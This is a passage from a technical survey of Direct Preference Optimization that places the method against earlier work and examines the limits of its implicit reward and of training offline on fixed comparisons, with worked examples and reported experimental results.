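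| Work | Step 1: closed-form optimum | Step 2: reward from the policy | Step 3: cancelling the normalising term | Step 4: fitting the policy to comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce, 1959; McFadden, 1974 | Uniform | Uniform | Yes, between two options | No; fits values to people's own choices |
| Rust, 1987; Hotz and Miller, 1993 | Uniform | Uniform | Yes, between two actions | No; fits rewards to behaviour |
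| Todorov, 2009; Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010 | Yes | Yes | No | No; the inverse method uses demonstrations |
| Ziebart and colleagues, 2008 and 2010 | Uniform | Implied | No | No; fits rewards to demonstrations |
| Boularias and colleagues, 2011 | Yes, for whole trajectories | Implied | No | No; fits rewards to demonstrations |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | No | No | No | Partly; scores behaviour by its similarity to the policy's |
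| Finn and colleagues, 2016; Fu and colleagues, 2017 | Uniform | Uniform, inside a classifier | No | No; uses demonstrations |
| Schulman and colleagues, 2017 | Yes | Yes, for estimated rewards | No; learns the term | No; uses observed rewards |
| Path consistency learning, 2017 | Uniform | Uniform | No; learns the term | No; uses observed rewards |
| ASAF, 2020 | No | No | Not needed | Partly; fits log-ratios to demonstrations |
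| IQ-Learn, 2021 | Uniform | Uniform, from a Q-function | No | No; uses demonstrations |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | No | No | No | No; fits a separate reward model |
| Khalifa and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | No | Noted for two texts | No; the target is known |
| Go and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | No | No | No; the reward is known |
| RRHF and SLiC-HF, 2023 | No | No | No | Yes, without a reference policy |
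| Inverse Preference Learning, 2023 | Yes | Yes, from a Q-function | No | Indirectly; fits a Q-function first |
| DPO, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The case for a recombination

Every part of the calculation was already in print. Todorov, and later Schulman and colleagues, had published steps 1 and 2 with a general reference policy. The cancellation in step 3 goes back to Luce, and SLiC-HF had trained a language model directly on human comparisons. The 2020 summarisation paper contained both of the formulas that DPO combines (see section 8).

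Hejna and Sadigh published Inverse Preference Learning in the same month, which also suggests that the idea was within reach. Both groups were at Stanford, and Hejna soon worked with Rafailov on contrastive preference learning, so this is weaker evidence than if two distant groups had reached the same result.

On this view, DPO was a well-chosen combination of known results, its theorem added little to them, and its success owed much to growing demand for cheaper ways to train language models on preferences.

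### The case for a new result

All four steps had been published before DPO, but no earlier row of the table contains all of them, and the missing steps limited the earlier methods. Inverse Preference Learning removed the reward network but still needed a reinforcement learning loop. ASAF removed the loop but could only imitate an expert. The direct version of SLiC-HF removed both the network and the loop, but its best policy wasn't the KL-regularised optimum. DPO removed both and kept that optimum as its target.

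The cancellation also matters more for complete texts than for the grids and melodies of the older papers, because the normalising sum over complete texts is far too large to compute. Human preference data already came in pairs with a shared prompt, but no one used the cancellation to train a language model in the nearly three years between the summarisation paper and DPO.

DPO arguably removed less than Rafailov and colleagues first suggested. The policy still contains a reward model, and dropping the reinforcement learning loop also removed the fresh responses it had supplied during training. Xie and colleagues restored that sampling because a fixed dataset may contain too few good responses. These objections concern the drawbacks of the simplification and don't identify an earlier method that had achieved it.

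The second reading is stronger under section 1's rule that an earlier work counts only for the steps it contains. The change of variables that Rafailov and colleagues emphasised was the less original part, since Schulman and colleagues had made nearly the same substitution in 2017. The new result was the loss. For two responses to the same prompt, the unknown constant in that substitution cancels, so human choices between them can train the policy directly.

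## 2023 to 2026: what the implicit reward can and cannot recover

A policy trained with DPO is also a reward model, since anyone with the reference model can calculate its log-ratios. Developers have used these log-ratios to rank responses, score steps of mathematical reasoning and label new training data. The older results on inverse reinforcement learning show part of what such a reward can recover, but experiments since 2024 have revealed limits that those results don't cover.

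### Credit for single tokens

DPO's implicit reward is determined only up to a constant for each prompt and up to shaping within a response (section 4). It can therefore rank two responses to the same prompt but can't compare responses to different prompts.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 7 × 8?" and each digit is one token. The reference model samples 5 or 6 as the first digit and 4 or 6 as the second, each with probability one half. The answer 56 has a total reward of 2, and every other answer has 0. With $\beta = 1$, the soft value is 0.954 at the prompt, 1.434 after a first digit of 5, and 0 after a first digit of 6.

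| Token | Reward given at the end | Reward given digit by digit | Log-ratio of the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 as the first digit | 0 | 1 | 0.479 |
| 6 after 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.566 |
| 4 after 5 | 0 | −1 | −1.434 |
| 6 as the first digit | 0 | 0 | −0.954 |
| Either digit after 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two reward columns give every complete answer the same total, so they predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. No number of comparisons between complete answers can tell them apart. The log-ratio matches neither column because it is an advantage, the token's reward plus the resulting change in soft value. The opening 5 gets a positive log-ratio because it keeps the correct answer possible. After an opening 6, the answer is already wrong, so neither second digit makes a difference.

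The log-ratio also depends on the reference model. If the reference model gave 6 a probability of 0.9 after 5, the log-ratios for the two digits of 56 would be 0.555 and 0.090. Most of the credit would move to the first digit, although the reward would be the same.

Earlier work had stated both ambiguities. Economists knew that choices leave a constant undetermined, and the shaping results from section 4 cover the token-level case. Fu and colleagues had also warned in 2017 that an advantage learned in one environment can mislead an agent in another.

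### Ranking unfamiliar responses

That warning concerned changes in how actions lead to new states, which don't occur in text generation because appending a token always has the same effect. Shaping also cancels in a comparison between two complete responses to the same prompt. With unlimited data and flexible networks, an implicit reward should therefore rank responses as well as a separate reward model. Researchers have tested whether this still holds with limited data and unfamiliar prompts or responses.

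In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each one both as an explicit reward model, which has an extra output layer for the score, and as a DPO model. Both versions were trained on one of three preference datasets, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons between the two on the held-out pairs, and in over 90% on the other datasets. There, the accuracy of the DPO model's implicit reward was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

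When Gemma-7B was trained on Anthropic's conversations, the implicit reward ranked 75.3% of held-out pairs from the same data correctly, compared with 71.7% for the explicit reward model. On the other datasets, the implicit reward's accuracy fell to 66.3%, below the explicit model's 68.3%.

Lin and colleagues also compared explicit and implicit reward models in further training. A Gemma-2B model wrote eight responses to each new prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 10.09% to 13.86% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.13% with the implicit one.

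Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, showed that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This contradicts a proposed explanation that its task is harder because it must learn both. An implicit reward can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one even if the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. With $\delta = \beta$, a model could separate right answers from wrong ones while its chance of writing a right answer rose from one in a billion to less than three in a billion.

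They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point of a network once. A DPO-trained model with 1 billion parameters never generated a correct route, though it identified the correct one in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model.

Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit reward's dependence on particular words. The simplest case is a response of one token. Let $h_x$ be the network's internal representation of the prompt and $u_y$ the vector of output weights for token $y$, so that

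$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = u_y\cdot h_x - \log\sum_v\exp(u_v\cdot h_x).$$

The softmax's sum over the vocabulary cancels when DPO subtracts the rejected token's log-probability from the chosen one's. So if training changes only the output weights, each update changes only those two tokens' vectors. Two tokens that never appeared in the training responses keep equal implicit rewards, and the model can't rank them better than chance. An explicit reward model scores the representation of the complete response, so it can rank new tokens correctly if responses with similar meanings have similar representations.

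For longer responses, raising the implicit reward of one response can lower that of a paraphrase. Razin and colleagues tested this with training prompts that contained statements, where the chosen responses agreed with the statements and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

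The larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average percentage of pairs that each type of reward model ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
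| Mathematics | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Razin and colleagues found that the implicit reward did much better than the explicit one when both were trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code, but they do not explain why. The result also conflicts with a test by Lin and colleagues, in which a Gemma-2B model trained on the same chat dataset ranked 71.7% of reasoning pairs correctly with its implicit reward and 83.0% with an explicit one. The evidence that implicit rewards handle new wording badly is therefore stronger than the evidence about how they handle new subjects.

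Implicit rewards sometimes still work when the wording is new. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, used a Llama 3 model trained with DPO on English preferences to judge responses in English and four other languages. They compared its choices with GPT-4o's on 100 pairs per language.

| Method | Average agreement with GPT-4o |
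|---|---|
| Implicit reward, English prompt and original response | 66% |
| Implicit reward, prompt and response in the same language | 59% |
| Implicit reward, response translated into English | 52% |
| Explicit reward model trained on multilingual preferences | 63% |

Yang and colleagues selected the pairs with the method in the first row, which probably favoured that method. The low score for translated responses still fits the finding that a change of wording can make the implicit reward unreliable.

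The older identifiability results did not predict the difference in generalisation because they assume that the demonstrator's probabilities are known exactly. The failure depends on how training a network on one response changes its scores for other responses.

### Rewards for steps of reasoning

In the beam-search experiment from section 9, a short search guided by a DPO model's token probabilities produced better summaries. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, offer a larger test of token-level credit. Outcome reward models score only the finished solution. Labels for individual steps are expensive, so Math-Shepherd generates them automatically by sampling several continuations after each step and checking whether they reach the correct answer. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, this takes 80 generated solutions for one problem.

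Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained an outcome reward model whose score is $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, leaving the prompt out of the notation. To score a partial solution $y_{\le t}$, they add up its log-ratios so far. That sum satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\big[\exp(r(y)/\beta)\big].$$

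The equation holds because the exponential on the right is $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and averaging it over the reference model's continuations gives $\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})$. The right-hand side is a soft value, so the equation is another form of the older theory. In the multiplication example, the opening 5 gets a score of 0.479.

The equation holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. It guarantees that the scores of partial solutions are consistent with those of complete solutions, but not that either set is correct. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the step scores are useful.

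Yuan and colleagues used 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, where each solution was labelled only as right or wrong. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with four losses and used the resulting models to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from each of three models, one of which was the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The last column shows how many problems each trained scorer solved when it wrote the answers itself.

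| Loss used to train the scorer | Accuracy of the chosen solutions | Scorer's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| NCA, another preference loss | 49.4% | 35.6% |
| Cross-entropy on right and wrong labels | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| KTO, a loss for unpaired responses | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| No further training, log-probability only | 45.8% | 45.2% |

Their own version of Math-Shepherd reached 47.8% and needed 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the DPO scorer did not improve it further. An implicit reward can therefore assign useful credit to steps without step labels. But the untrained model's log-probabilities already reached 45.8%, so training with DPO added 4.6 percentage points.

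The last column, where accuracy falls by almost half, is harder to reconcile with DPO's theorem. If the log-ratios were accurate for all responses, the same model would also be the best policy, and its accuracy should have risen. As with the Hamiltonian cycles, a model can learn to recognise good solutions without learning to write them.

PRIME, published by Ganqu Cui and colleagues in 2025, uses these scores during reinforcement learning. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes it as training the reward model online, using only the correctness of each sampled solution. In each round, the policy generates several solutions to a problem, and their labels update a second language model, whose log-ratios then provide a reward for every token. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, PRIME combines these token rewards with the reward for the final answer and uses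 the policy's other solutions to the same problem as a baseline.

Unlike DPO, PRIME needs a separate reward model, but its online updates keep that model's training data close to the policy's current outputs. This should reduce the problem that Lin and colleagues measured. The shaping theorem also supports the design, because accurate token log-ratios add up to the outcome reward minus a constant for the prompt, so they give earlier feedback without changing which solution is best.

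*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticises implicit process rewards because training fits the total for a complete response to its label, but the scores are then used on partial responses. In the multiplication example, suppose the data contain only 56, marked right, and 64, marked wrong. The model can fit both labels by giving all the credit for 56 to its first digit, or all to its second. Separating the credit for the two digits requires an answer such as 54, which begins correctly and then goes wrong. How well token-level credit works therefore depends on whether the training data contain such branching solutions.

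*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) still includes the implicit process reward model among its trained baselines. The other models in that comparison mark the end of each step with a blank line, but the implicit model cannot, because inserting extra tokens would change the probabilities it uses to calculate rewards.

### Tool results and user replies

The last limit appears when something other than the model adds text. A search engine's results or a user's replies are random from the model's point of view. Section 4 gave the sum of the log-ratios along a path with random transitions. With a reference policy, and with $R(\tau)$ for the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$, that sum is

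$$\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi^\ast(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = R(\tau) - V(s_0) - L(\tau), \qquad L(\tau) = \sum_t\Big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big]\Big).$$

$L$ measures luck, or how much better the states turned out than expected. When we subtract the formula for a second trajectory with the same prompt, $V(s_0)$ cancels but the two luck terms remain:

$$\beta\log\text{-ratio}(\tau_1) - \beta\log\text{-ratio}(\tau_2) = R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2) - \big[L(\tau_1) - L(\tau_2)\big].$$

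DPO's loss leaves out the bracket, which can reverse what the model learns. Suppose an agent can answer from memory for a reward of 1, or search the web first. The search finds a useful page 20% of the time, which leads to a reward of 10. Otherwise the reward is 0. The reference policy chooses each option half the time, and $\beta = 1$.

| Search result | Probability | Reward compared with memory | Optimal log-ratio compared with memory | People who prefer the search |
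|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 20% | +9 | +1 | 99.99% |
| Useless | 80% | −1 | +1 | 27% |

Searching has an expected reward of 2, twice that of the alternative, so the optimal policy searches 73% of the time. But people who judge the results prefer the search in only 41.5% of comparisons. The agent has to decide before it knows what the search will find, so DPO can fit only one log-ratio difference to both rows. The trained agent therefore searches 41.5% of the time, less often than the reference policy.

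The error comes from using choices instead of numerical rewards. The reward differences in the table average exactly 1, which is the correct log-ratio difference, so fitting them with a squared loss, as in *REBEL*, would give the right answer here. The error also disappears if both trajectories contain the same search result and differ only in what the agent does next, since the luck is then the same.

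This limit follows from Ziebart's 2010 policy formula by addition, but nobody seems to have stated it for comparisons of trajectories before May 2023. Inverse Preference Learning avoided the error by keeping the expected next value in its formula for the reward.

A year later, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues suggested that DPO on full trajectories could teach web-browsing agents to explore optimally. Their derivation assumes deterministic transitions, but live search engines and human users don't respond deterministically.

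*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) sums log-ratios over an agent's actions, with the agent's previous policy as the reference. The paper shows that the resulting loss is a Bradley-Terry model with a reward for each step. This follows from defining those rewards as log-ratios, but in a random environment their sum may not equal the reward the agent earned. The paper also notes that PRIME works only for tasks with a right or wrong outcome.

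Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, addressed the fact that the normalising terms don't cancel over several turns. They moved the penalty from the policy to its occupancy measure $d(s,a)$, which describes how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. If an agent could choose any such distribution, step 1 of DPO's derivation would give

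$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{d^\ast(s,a)}{d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} + \beta\log Z,$$

with the same $Z$ for every state. A trajectory with $T$ steps then contains $T$ copies of $\beta\log Z$, which cancel only between trajectories of equal length. Shi and colleagues therefore also normalise for length, and report that their loss was effective on three agent datasets. However, an agent can't choose its state frequencies freely, because it has to reach a state before acting there and the environment partly decides which states it reaches. Relative entropy policy search, described in section 3, needed a separate value function to enforce this.

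*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) introduces MTPO, an algorithm that uses a Q-function to estimate how a conversation continued from the current state would compare with one conducted by another policy from the beginning. Because this estimate averages over what might happen next, the model doesn't get credit for a lucky reply from the user. MTPO then improves the policy separately in each state, with a KL penalty on each update, and the paper proves that this solves the multi-turn problem. The drawback is that MTPO has to estimate values, which DPO had made unnecessary for single responses.

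## 2023 to 2026: learning from a fixed set of comparisons

DPO trains on comparisons that people made before training began. As the model changes, it starts to write responses unlike those in the data, and it gets no feedback on them. Work on imitation learning and reinforcement learning had described several forms of this problem by 2023.

### What was known before DPO

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed a learner that imitates an expert and makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert visits. One mistake can lead to an unfamiliar state, where the learner may keep making mistakes until the end. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can therefore grow as $\varepsilon T^2$ instead of $\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, a learner that never recovers makes 4.9 mistakes on average instead of 0.1. In 2011, they and Geoffrey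 Gordon proposed dataset aggregation (DAgger). The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on the new and old answers together. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to $T$, provided that recovering from one adds only a limited loss.

Offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed record of actions and rewards, has a related problem that Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup named extrapolation error in 2019. The network has to extrapolate the values of actions missing from the record, and the maximum in Q-learning tends to select estimates that are too high (see section 5). An agent that could act would try those actions and discover the error, but an agent limited to a fixed record can't.

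Conservative Q-learning, published by Aviral Kumar and colleagues in 2020, adds a penalty that lowers the values of other actions relative to the recorded one:

$$\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_{\text{data}}).$$

For the softmax policy $\exp(Q-V)$, this equals $-\log\pi(a_{\text{data}}\mid s)$, the ordinary imitation loss.

In 2021, Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang proved that a learner can do nearly as well as the best policy if the data cover what that policy does. The learner has to subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated value, a principle known as pessimism. Without pessimism, guarantees usually require the data to cover every policy the learner might choose.

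Two results before DPO concerned rewards learned from comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained a second reward model on its labels. Optimising the second model's score too far lowered the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

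$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

which peaks at $d = \exp(a/b-1)$ and then falls. In January 2023, Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao studied rewards that are linear in known features. They proved that optimising the fitted reward can fail where a pessimistic version succeeds.

### A response that nobody judged

Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. People compare only the first two, and 99% of them prefer the first. With $\beta = 1$, many policies fit this preference under DPO, because it requires only that the first response's log-ratio exceed the second's by about 4.6.

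| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response, never judged | Fitted preference for the first | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% | 0 |
| Most probability on the third | 0.04 | 0.0003 | 0.9597 | 99% | 1.022 |
| Third unchanged | 0.695 | 0.005 | 0.3 | 99% | 0.363 |
| Separate score for each response | 0.924 | 0.007 | 0.069 | 99% | 0.646 |

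The loss is the same for the last three rows. Lowering the log-ratios of both judged responses by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged, and the lost probability goes to the third response because the probabilities must sum to one.

The loss allows the outcome in the second row but doesn't require it. If the model had a separate adjustable score for each response, each update would raise the first score, lower the second by the same amount and leave the third unchanged, which leads to the outcome in the last row. In a language model, responses share parameters, so an update based on the first two can also raise the third.

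A separate reward model can cause the same error. If it scored the third response 3.47 higher than the first, the KL-regularised optimum would be the policy in the second row. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, proved that every optimum of the two-stage method also minimises DPO's loss, but that some policies that minimise DPO's loss are not optima of the two-stage method. In their counterexample, the third response has a reference probability of exactly zero, which rules it out for PPO but not for DPO. A softmax never gives a probability of zero, so in practice what matters is which of many possible solutions each method finds.

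Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO using eight prompts, eight responses and small networks. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response was not in the comparisons. The reward model also overrated some responses that were not in the comparisons, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) argued more generally that infinitely many policies can minimise the loss, including some that favour responses outside the data, because a dataset has far fewer comparisons than there are possible responses. They trained a small recurrent network on a tree of decisions with a single recorded preference between two paths. Whether trained with DPO, SLiC (a margin loss) or IPO (which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one),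 the network gave substantial probability to some paths outside the data.

### DPO against PPO

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons labelled for helpfulness and safety. They started from Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. In iterative DPO, the model generated new responses, a reward model labelled them, and the latest model became the next reference.

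| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness, relative to a released model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after more fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

The extra fine-tuning and iterative DPO both reduced the mismatch between the model and the recorded comparisons, the first by changing the reference model and the second by changing the comparisons. Both improved safety, as the coverage explanation predicts. But iterative DPO remained much less helpful than PPO, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

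The gap between PPO and DPO was larger on programming problems. On the CodeContests benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. It solved 15.2% of the problems before preference training, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after DPO, which left it writing meaningless fragments of code. On APPS, PPO raised the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts from 38.6% to 44.4%, but iterative DPO lowered it to 34.2%, even though test cases supplied nearly perfect labels.

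PPO needed careful tuning to do this. Without larger batches, normalised advantages and a slowly updated reference model, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, fewer than before training. The gap between PPO and DPO was much smaller in ordinary dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 42% of cases, DPO's in 30%, and neither in the rest.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

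In the two-stage method, over-optimisation means that the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. DPO doesn't produce a separate score to monitor, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same decline in quality. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

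For all three losses, win rates first rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. With weak regularisation, the models performed best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the decline with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence did about as well as the formula. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

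At any given model size, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was almost unrelated to win rate, so a developer can't use this accuracy to decide when to stop training. A length penalty didn't remove the decline. The smaller models' log-ratios depended much more strongly on response length, which suggests that a model with limited capacity extrapolates from simple features.

### How much the data must cover

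Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compared the coverage that DPO and the two-stage method need. They assumed that the responses in the comparisons come from the reference policy. Global coverage then means that no possible policy makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference does:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C \quad\text{for every policy, prompt and response.}$$

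Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of DPO's implicit reward on the reference policy's responses. Under global coverage, DPO's policy falls short of the optimum by $O(C\sqrt{\varepsilon})$. Without global coverage, even a small error can make the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite. Suppose the reference policy never produces a third response, and the implicit rewards of the other two are both 0.01 too low. With $\beta = 0.1$, their probabilities are $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of the correct ones. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, which has zero probability under the reference policy, so the KL divergence is infinite.

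Because a language model gives every response some probability, $C$ is finite in practice but enormous. If the reference model gives each token of a 50-token response a probability of 0.1, the whole response has a probability of $10^{-50}$. The theorem then guarantees almost nothing, though DPO may still work.

The two-stage method needs less coverage if the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$. The optimal policy then has a KL divergence of at most $2R/\beta$ from the reference, so the data have to cover only policies within that distance. This advantage comes from limiting the scores, which is standard practice for reward models but has no natural equivalent for DPO's log-ratios. The guarantee can also be weak, since with $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy can still make a response up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as it is under the reference.

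Song and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It trains on the recorded pairs with DPO's loss, but also samples new responses from the current model and penalises the KL divergence measured on them, which doesn't require anyone to judge them. In the example with one unjudged response, the drifted policy writes the third response 96% of the time, so the drift would show up in the penalty almost immediately.

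On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The KL divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger one. PPO still had higher win rates in earlier work with a similar set-up, so measuring the penalty on new samples removes only part of the difference from PPO.

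### Fresh responses as a form of DAgger

Online DPO goes further by having a judge compare the model's new responses. Like DAgger, it collects labels for the learner's current behavior rather than someone else's earlier behavior. If people compared the third response in the example with the first, comparisons would link all three responses, and only one policy would fit the preferences exactly.

The analogy has two limits. DAgger collects new labels from the expert, while online DPO often takes its labels from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. DAgger also teaches a learner to recover from its mistakes. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that this benefit carries over to a language model, which can't delete what it has written unless it has something like the backspace action described in section 7. Online DPO therefore resembles DAgger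 mainly in how it collects data. Online DPO also doesn't guarantee that the model will try good responses it almost never writes, a problem that exploratory preference optimization addresses.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reported that online methods clearly outperformed offline ones. Its tests suggested that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain the gap by itself. Models trained offline were better than those trained online at choosing between two responses but worse at writing them. The DPO-trained models in section 10 showed the same pattern.

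Rafailov, Sharma, Ermon and Finn, who had all worked on DPO, co-wrote *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). The paper groups training on the model's own samples with losses that lower the probability of rejected responses, because both are "mode-seeking", meaning that they concentrate probability on some of the best responses instead of spreading it over everything in the data. On this account, offline DPO already benefits from such a loss, and training on fresh samples can improve it further.

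### Pessimism through the chi-squared divergence

New responses and labels aren't always affordable. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, kept the fixed dataset and changed the penalty. They add the chi-squared divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right],$$

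to the KL penalty. If $z$ is the ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the reference's, steps 1 and 2 of DPO's derivation now give

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,(z + \log z) + \text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

The constant still cancels between two responses, so chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO) changes DPO's loss only by replacing $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference's, and by limiting extreme differences. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy can make a response at most about 9 times as likely as the reference does. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is about 22,000 times.

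This divergence also bounds the error of a fitted reward on another policy's responses. If the fitted reward differences have an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses, the average error is at most of order $\sqrt{(1+D_{\chi^2})\,\varepsilon}$ when one of the responses comes from the other policy. Penalising $D_{\chi^2}$ therefore allows for uncertainty in the reward, much as Jin and colleagues did. Huang and colleagues proved that the amount of data $\chi$PO needs to compete with a given policy depends on how well the reference covers that policy. The amount DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy in the model class.

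They illustrate the difference with a common response worth 0.5 and two rare ones, one worth 1 and one worth 0. Suppose each dataset has ten comparisons between responses sampled from a reference policy. That policy produces the common response 50% of the time, each rare one 5% of the time, and a fourth response, also worth 0, the remaining 40%. About 12% of such datasets contain neither rare response, so the learner can't determine which one is good. If it selects the wrong one and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's policy produces the worthless rare response 94% of the time. The policy from $\chi$PO produces it 26% of the time and the common response 72% of the time.

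Huang and colleagues then trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline's.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | $\chi$PO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

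With the usual settings in the first row, the two methods performed about equally. The new penalty helped when training ran longer or $\beta$ was much smaller, so its main benefit here was to reduce the harm from poorly chosen settings. The experiment covers only one small model and one task.

The $\chi$PO loss alone does not exclude the unjudged-response example either. At $\beta = 1$, probabilities of 0.04, 0.00033 and 0.9597 also fit the 99% preference, because the third response still does not appear in the loss. The theorem avoids this case by assuming that implicit rewards have a limited range and that the judged responses come from the reference policy, which would produce the third one 30% of the time.

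Several other groups had added an imitation term to DPO to make it pessimistic. For a softmax policy, this term has the same form as the penalty in conservative Q-learning. Huang and colleagues proved that DPO with this term can still fail unless the set of possible policies is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. They consider this condition unrealistic for language models.

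### Why reinforcement learning should help at all

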